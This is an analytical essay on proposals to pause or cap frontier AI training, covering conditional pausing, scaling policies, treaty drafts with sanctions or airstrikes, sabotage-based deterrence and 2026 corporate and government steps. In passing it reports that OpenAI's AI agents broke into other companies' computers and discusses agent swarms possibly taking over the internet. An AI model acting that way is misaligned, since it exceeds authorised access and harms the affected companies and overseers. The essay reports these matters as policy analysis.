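Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a halt that begins only when there is evidence of danger. Their *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
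5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

If tests showed, for example, that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, every participating company would stop the relevant work until it could reliably prevent its own models from doing this. This exit condition is much easier to state than MIRI's because it concerns a specific danger that testers have already found.

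Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or hire a common auditor and stop whenever any of their models failed. In the fourth version, a law would require the tests and the pause. They considered antitrust law a serious obstacle, because a pact among competitors to hold back their products can violate it.

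AI companies were adopting the simpler idea of each company pausing on its own. Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and ARC Evaluations, an organisation that tests AI models, promoted the same approach. Under such a policy, a company tests its models as they grow and introduces stricter safeguards when the models reach certain levels of capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to stop until they are.

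### Who had to prove what?

These policies started an argument in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, whose topics included "responsible capabilities scaling". Max Tegmark wrote that the term sounded like the work of the lobbyists who invented "clean coal". Miotti and Wasil made the full case against it.

Miotti and Wasil objected mainly that scaling policies reverse the burden of proof. In nuclear power, for example, a company must show that its reactor is acceptably safe before running it. Under a scaling policy, a company may keep building larger models until a test shows that one is dangerous, which may be too late if the danger is extinction. Miotti and Wasil wanted developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" in advance, and to stay below the threshold if they could not.

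They also complained that nobody outside the company enforced the policies, that the lists of dangerous capabilities were incomplete, and that Anthropic admitted it did not yet know what safeguards its most advanced future models would need. Their claim that the policies did not require a company to say whether it would pause was too sweeping, since Anthropic had promised in its policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

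The other side also had a good case. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. Since it was not, he favoured scaling policies as a compromise that people with very different views of the risk could accept. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. A company that thinks dangerous models are decades away would lose a great deal by stopping now, but nothing by promising to stop if one appears sooner. Once companies have set up tests and agreed on what would count as danger, a government can turn the promise into law.

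Defenders could also argue that the critics' standard would work as a ban, since Miotti and Wasil admitted that nobody yet knew how to meet it. Miotti and Wasil might reply that a ban is the correct result if nobody knows how to make the technology safe. But then the disagreement is over whether to ban it, and the comparison with nuclear power does little to settle that, because nuclear regulators set a standard that real reactors can meet.

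The choice matters most when tests are inconclusive. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed model is dangerous, *B* the benefit if it is safe, and *H* the harm if it is not. On average, training it is worthwhile only if

*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be ten times the benefit, the company can go ahead at any risk below about 9 per cent. If it would be 10,000 times the benefit, the risk must be below 0.01 per cent, and no existing test can establish that. So someone worried about ordinary accidents can sensibly presume a model is safe until a test shows otherwise, but someone who takes extinction seriously can presume this only with strong independent reasons to think the model is too weak to cause it.

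### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In March 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposed a treaty that would make governments responsible for a conditional halt. The group had first suggested the idea in *TIME* the year before, according to its announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025). The full proposal is in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, and relies on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that Britain, the United States and several other countries had set up to test models. It would work as follows:

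1. The institutes set a training-compute threshold, above which a model needs oversight. They can revise it and add other measures.
2. While a developer builds a model above the threshold, public testers examine it at intervals the institutes approve. They can look at its internal workings as well as its answers.
3. Accredited private auditors check whether the company protects the model from theft, manages risks properly and has a culture in which staff take safety seriously.
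4. The institutes judge whether the risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control is acceptable. They may ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated figure.
5. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the member states make the developer pause.

The treaty would cover military models, require the United States and China to join, and make no exception for an international laboratory. It sets a threshold for oversight but none for prohibition, so a company could train a model of any size as long as the institutes were satisfied.

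The proposal leaves the dispute of 2023 partly unresolved. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But in the next, states pause development if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. After an inconclusive audit, a company could keep training by arguing that the institutes had not determined that the risk was unacceptable. The recommendations have no separate rule for resuming, but a pause would presumably end once the institutes were convinced.

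The institutes would also depend on the governments whose companies they were judging. An institute may be able to do sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so others would have to accept its results. If the American institute approved a model that Chinese officials considered dangerous, those officials would have to trust a rival's tests or demand access to one of its most valuable secrets. China did not have an official national institute when the proposal appeared, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

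### How much can the tests show?

A conditional halt is only as reliable as the tests that trigger it. Small changes in a prompt can greatly alter a model's score, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty would rely on such institutes for a judgement that at least one of them says its tests alone cannot support.

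Positive results are hard to interpret too. Luca Righetti, whose argument the same review describes, points out that a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an amateur build a biological weapon. He wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one with a model's help. Such a trial would give a much clearer reason to pause than a quiz score, but it would take longer, and the developer would keep training in the meantime unless a rule made it wait.

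Righetti thinks a model that cannot do even a simple test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect. This is the easiest safety case to make, and researchers expect developers to rely on it first. But it works only for weak models, which least need a halt. If a model does have the skill, the developer would have to show that safeguards or the model's own aims prevent the skill from being used, and research on how to show this is at an early stage.

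Scher and colleagues take this uncertainty as a reason to stop early. They add that while governments wait for a test result, more chips spread around the world and some states may build secret facilities, and both would make a later halt harder to enforce. Supporters of conditional halts can reply that a failed test might create the political will that MIRI admits does not exist yet. Both points are plausible, and a government could address them by setting up chip monitoring now and leaving the ban until later.

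In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Miotti and Wasil had noted this weakness in 2023: a company could already set its policy aside if it thought a competitor was creating too much risk. The change supports their complaint about enforcement more than the one about the burden of proof, because a company could abandon a promise to prove safety just as easily. Of the four versions that Alaga and Schuett described, only the last, a legal duty to test and pause, would have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its commitment, and it would also have bound its competitors.

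## What would happen to a state that refused?

A national law can bind every company in a country, but no comparable authority exists between countries. A treaty creates no duties for a state that never joins, and a state that joins can usually leave. Anyone drafting a worldwide compute cap must therefore decide how to respond to a government that keeps training models above the limit. Proposals range from withholding chips to bombing data centres.

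### Yudkowsky's airstrike

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster. He argued that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that made large training runs less likely.

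Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky later explained that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and that the risk he meant was that the country whose data centre was destroyed might retaliate with nuclear weapons. But he maintained that states should destroy the data centre even if it belonged to a nuclear power.

He said this openly because he thought countries should know in advance what would lead others to use force, and he cited the First World War as a warning of what happens when they don't. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* makes a related point, that lawful force is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A strike on a data centre could meet that description only if the rule was public beforehand and the government had a real chance to stop.

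### Withholding chips

Other 2023 proposals relied on trade. MAGIC combined export controls on outsiders with shared benefits for members, and Trager and colleagues added an import ban. Miotti's treaty, however, provided only for the peaceful settlement of disputes.

Refusing to sell chips could be a powerful sanction because few companies can make them. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain.

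The September 2025 treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* turns this into detailed trade rules. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. The agency would be more careful about sales of chip-making machines, considering whether the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. It would normally refuse sales of AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members. Non-members would also need the agency's authorisation to buy other advanced chips, defined as those made to a 28-nanometre standard or better. Factories reached that standard around 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A country that refused to sign could suffer economically even if it had no interest in training AI.

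Export controls would do little to stop a small breach by a country that already had chips, but they could keep it far from the frontier. Suppose the country owns 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run would reach the cap in about a month, but one the size of Grok 4's, at 500 times the cap, would take nearly 40 years. The controls would become less effective if training methods kept improving. If efficiency tripled each year, then after three years the same chips could match Grok 4 with a run of about 18 months.

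Scher and colleagues' November agreement would begin with these controls and add diplomacy and economic sanctions if the controls failed. Sanctions have had mixed results against nuclear programmes. Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and kept its weapons despite sanctions.

Scher and colleagues suggest ways to disable a country's chips if it leaves the agreement. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's clusters that could shut them down permanently. New chips could instead need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Both methods work only on chips built or modified for the purpose, so a country that had never joined might have no such chips.

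### Who decides that a state has broken the rules?

In both 2025 drafts, a dispute between members starts with a complaint. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining government can take the matter to the Executive Council and ask for an inspection of the suspected site. The council can then find a violation, demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members use force.

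Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They cut this to five, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting alone. In five days, a site with 100,000 of the chips described above could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 17 times the cap, but it would need about 145 days to match the compute used to train Grok 4. If intelligence agencies noticed a run of that size early, there would be time for an inspection and for sanctions to begin, though perhaps not for them to work.

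A majority of the September treaty's council could find a violation. Under the November agreement, the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself, so the process would work best against other countries. A country outside the agreement would not have the right members have to five days to explain themselves.

### When could a state use force?

Under Article XII of both drafts, any single member may take what the drafters call Protective Actions. It needs "credible evidence" that a state or another actor, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules, or is about to. It does not need the council's permission. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the member should first try other measures, such as:

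- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- asset restrictions
- visa bans
- an appeal to the UN Security Council

After that, the member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military means. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The council would review the action and could punish a member that had gone too far. In the November version, however, a country on the council could presumably veto criticism of its own airstrike.

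Together, these rules set a lower bar for force than Article XII appears to set alone. Under the legal presumption in both drafts, an unauthorised training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, smaller than DeepSeek-R1's, could count as an attempt to build a superintelligence. The proportionality requirement should prevent an airstrike over such a run, but the state considering the strike would decide whether it was proportionate.

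The evidence against such a state could also be wrong. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to distinguish training from inference even with access to a site, and a state that had refused to sign would probably refuse inspectors as well.

The legal basis is weak too. The drafters cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and stretch it to cover a training run that might lead to a superintelligence. One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that has not attacked anybody. The reader thought Israel had been right to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 but did not accept the attack as a legal precedent. Governments may well use force anyway if they think their survival is at stake,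 but Article XII would then describe their plans more than give them legal authority.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Eight months before MIRI published its agreement, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that a similar threat already existed. The paper called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

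Their reasoning starts with a state that races to build a superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals. Rivals have reason to stop the project either way, so they will sabotage it. Because the racing state can foresee this, it may decide not to try.

The sabotage could escalate in stages:

1. Spies collect information about the project.
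2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training run, for example by making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons hit the data centre or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think an attacker would probably not need missiles. Training runs often go wrong without sabotage, so the target might never learn that somebody had interfered. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

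*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. It also argues that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, and that states would break a treaty that was not backed by the threat of force. MIRI's drafts, which came later, include both verification and force, so this criticism applies much more strongly to Miotti's treaty.

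The sabotage plan sets no compute cap, so a state has to guess when a rival government will consider its project dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and want states to agree on the stages of escalation, keep data centres away from cities, promise not to fortify them, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs a chatbot. Deterrence may start without negotiations, but keeping it stable would require agreements that begin to resemble a treaty.

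MIRI expects the United States and China to enforce the halt together, mostly against weaker states, whereas in the sabotage plan they threaten each other. If one of them broke MIRI's agreement and vetoed any action by the council, the other would have only Article XII to rely on, and the two would be in much the position that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

It is unclear whether either plan influenced the other. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 work by Hendrycks, presumably this one, when they warn that AI could provoke first strikes. For Article XII itself, they point to the UN Charter and to international action against Iran and Iraq. The draft treaty still permits the airstrike from Yudkowsky's essay, but sanctions would normally come first.

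### Does one defector endanger everyone?

All these threats rest on the premise that a single state could endanger the whole world. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to stop every state, it would be a failure, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Most people still think the treaty was worth having, because four more nuclear powers are far better than 20. Scher and colleagues reject this reasoning for superintelligence because they consider one superintelligent system as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

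If the premise is wrong, and a refusing state would gain only a somewhat better chatbot or cyberweapon, export controls and sanctions are probably enough. They would slow most countries down, and other states could tolerate a few failures. But anyone who accepts the premise has to ask what happens when these measures fail, and will find it hard to rule out force altogether.

The right response to a refusing state depends partly on why it is dangerous. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building one is suicidal, and persuasion may be the best response. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this argument in its online supplement, which describes the governments most likely to cheat as those that see the technology as a strategic asset. If the builder might keep control and dominate the world, understanding the technology better could make a government want it more. Threats then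 matter much more, which is why they are central to the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Would threats of force cause a war?

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the likelihood that his own plan would start a nuclear war. Other critics thought a treaty could rule out any action that risked nuclear war and still be enforced in other ways.

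The disagreement is easier to see with four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a data centre will cause a catastrophe if left alone, and *r* the chance that destroying it will start a nuclear war. Let *H* and *W* be the harm from each. Even if the strike is certain to work, it reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × *H* > *r* × *W*

Suppose extinction is ten times as bad as nuclear war and a strike carries a 1 per cent risk of starting a nuclear war. The strike is then worthwhile if the data centre has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction. Yudkowsky would put the chance far higher for a project close to superintelligence. The chance must be far lower for a training run just above 10^24 FLOP, at least with the methods of 2025, because people already use larger models safely. MIRI set its cap low to leave a wide margin for error, but a wider margin makes it harder to justify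 force against somebody who has only just exceeded the cap. A government could exploit this by exceeding the cap a little at a time.

Scher and colleagues answer that their deterrent depends on making the threat of force explicit. Similar agreements often leave it unstated, but Scher and colleagues think clarity makes countries less likely to test the threat and lets the drafters limit how members use force. They describe narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, and say they are needed to deter leaders who wrongly believe that a superintelligence would benefit them.

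Members would also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression or answer it with reprisals. This could prevent a war between members, but a country that had never joined would have made no such promise.

Their precedents are reasonable evidence that a coalition could attack a data centre in a country without nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's harder case, in which the data centre belongs to a nuclear power. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges by 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American and British aircraft attacked Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. None of these attacks led to nuclear war, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and Iran still responded to the 2025 strikes with missiles.

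## Has any government or AI company adopted a ceiling?

By early December 2026, no government had publicly adopted a binding ceiling on training compute, and no leading AI company had accepted one for itself. Governments and companies had taken up other ideas from 2023, such as short halts, outside inspectors and a hotline. Most of these steps came after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' computers.

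### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The Bletchley summit fell short of the grade that Miotti and Wasil had defined as "adequate". That grade required a limit on scaling, and it required governments to agree that developers must prove very advanced systems safe before building them and that later summits should set up an international regime. The summit set no limit, and on the other two points, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union agreed only to meet again. But both the United States and China signed, which was an achievement in itself.

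At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This was a kind of conditional ceiling, but each company would set its own. On Miotti and Wasil's scale, it was still "insufficient". In 2025 Meta wrote that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. In September 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted both promises and complained that neither company had taken meaningful steps to honour them.

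The Paris summit of February 2025 moved further from a ceiling. US Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

Between the Seoul and Paris meetings, James N. Baker (not the Baker who studied nuclear inspections) observed in *International law and advanced AI* (2024) that most international AI governance was still non-binding. He attributed this partly to the traditional reluctance of the United States and China to accept international law that limits their sovereignty or national security. Pope Francis, who was also a head of state, had called for a binding treaty on AI, but not for a compute limit. Baker thought a security incident with global impact might change governments' minds. The break-ins of July 2026 were a small test of that prediction, and the American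 government's main responses so far have been voluntary.

### Has any legislator proposed a number?

The FLOP thresholds in President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act triggered duties, and so would the one in a 2025 Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying. A developer that complied could train a model of any size.

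Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026, proposing a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence everywhere.

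The summary gives no compute figure and defines superintelligence by what a system can do. Part of the definition, an AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", closely resembles the definition in MIRI's drafts but appears without attribution. The other part covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, had said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Read literally, the ban could therefore apply to a product already on the market.

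The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats have since won a majority in the next Congress, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that President Trump could veto any AI law it passed.

### The staff letter and OpenAI's pauses

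On 28 July 2026, staff at the companies building frontier models published a one-sentence statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The list later grew to more than 1,290 names, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

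The staff who signed wanted the US government to help build the tools for a verifiable slowdown, in case one ever became necessary. They asked for the tools before any halt, much as Baker's study of nuclear inspections had advised, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for the halt first.

OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". It had written much the same about compute in February 2023.

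OpenAI had just paused some of its own work. Altman said the July break-ins had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that in September the company again paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. These pauses went further than any response to the 2023 letter, but OpenAI alone decided when to stop, its rivals did not have to stop with it, and neither pause had a compute threshold.

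### What does "pacing" mean?

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He worried that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

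Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason to doubt that six months of laboratory research would have achieved much. But the letter also proposed using the time to develop audits and a system to track computing power, and Amodei signed a request for tools of that kind in July 2026.

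Altman agreed with the September essay and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also supported it, but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public while research continued at about the same speed. A compute cap applies before release, so withholding capabilities from the public would not achieve its purpose.

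Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that sets no limit on training. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump had told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general.

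### Speed limits measured in days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would let regulators block a frontier company's training run, release or internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather set thresholds for capability than cap compute. A model could cross a threshold only if safety had improved to match, and a qualified agency would set the thresholds. He gave no values for them. His proposal is much closer to the licensing plans of 2023 than to the treaty drafts.

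He did propose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days, and each one depends entirely on help from the last. A 14-day wait would reduce its output from about 3 models a year to 2.7, and a 90-day wait to 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model while they waited.

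Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That is less than a quarter of the six months the open letter asked for, and Amodei acknowledges that the delay is short compared with the gaps between competitors. He calls these measures experiments, so the company could drop them.

Outside checking has advanced further. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. METR reported that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing nearly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because the company used its own AI, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded that the AI companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had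 promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Treaty inspectors would face the same difficulty, and their hosts would be much less cooperative.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each agreed threshold. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as Miotti and Wasil had wanted, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

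OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's uncertainty about the next token is roughly equivalent to a choice among 7.4 equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is better. One advantage of a perplexity threshold over a fixed compute cap is that it accounts for more efficient training methods, which let a model reach a lower perplexity with the same FLOP.

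Comparing different companies' models is harder. If one company uses tokens twice as long as another's, two models that predict the same page equally well could have perplexities of 9 and 3. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges this problem, and also that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' progress on the measure, but the values come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI did not propose a value for the first threshold, which would depend on whether developers could still monitor what their models were doing.

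### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September but did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Their governments did announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official statements. The main difference is that the White House writes "SI" where Beijing writes "AI".

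Miotti had also proposed a hotline in his draft treaty, though the idea more likely came from Cold War hotlines than from his draft. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, the first country's government could use the hotline to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The hotline would not stop anyone from training the model behind those agents.

Trump and Xi were due to take the idea further at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting on 18 and 19 November. The day before, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety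 talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

| Step | Number | Halt | Outside checking | Closest idea from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company sets its own risk level | Promised if safeguards fail | Not required | Scaling policies |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | None | None | Requested | Verification research |
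| OpenAI's pauses, July and September 2026 | None | Yes, by one company | None required | Open letter's pause |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | None in the summary | Pause, then a permanent ban on superintelligence | Federal agency | Miotti's ban on superintelligence |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | None | External auditor | Open letter's independent audits |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | None | None | None | Miotti's hotline |
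| Anthropic's measures, autumn 2026 | 14-day wait, six-week delay | Pre-training of one model | METR researchers | OpenAI's limit on the rate of growth |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Perplexity, no value | Until safeguards are ready | Unspecified | Proof of safety before scaling |

### Why refuse a ceiling?

Trump's reason is economic growth. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A government that expects gains on that scale, and believes people will stay in control, sees mostly drawbacks in a cap. Trump also sees AI as a contest, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

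Chinese objections concern who would benefit from a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting its access to advanced chips. A slowdown on those terms would help preserve the American lead.

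Amodei opposes a halt for three reasons: he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a long halt would lead to many deaths that AI could have helped prevent. MIRI's agreement could authorise large training runs for medicine, but those runs might not lead to the same discoveries as more capable general models.

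People who want a ban mainly doubt that companies can build such systems safely. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Anyone who shares that view would see little value in a 90-day wait. Casar replied to the November essay that slowing down is not enough and that the law must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

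The argument that a halt would help rivals is strongest against a halt by one country, and it does not apply to a verified halt that includes China. Amodei says American companies are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American halt longer than that could give up the lead. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would not, his case against a pause depends on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no argument in the essay for that confidence.
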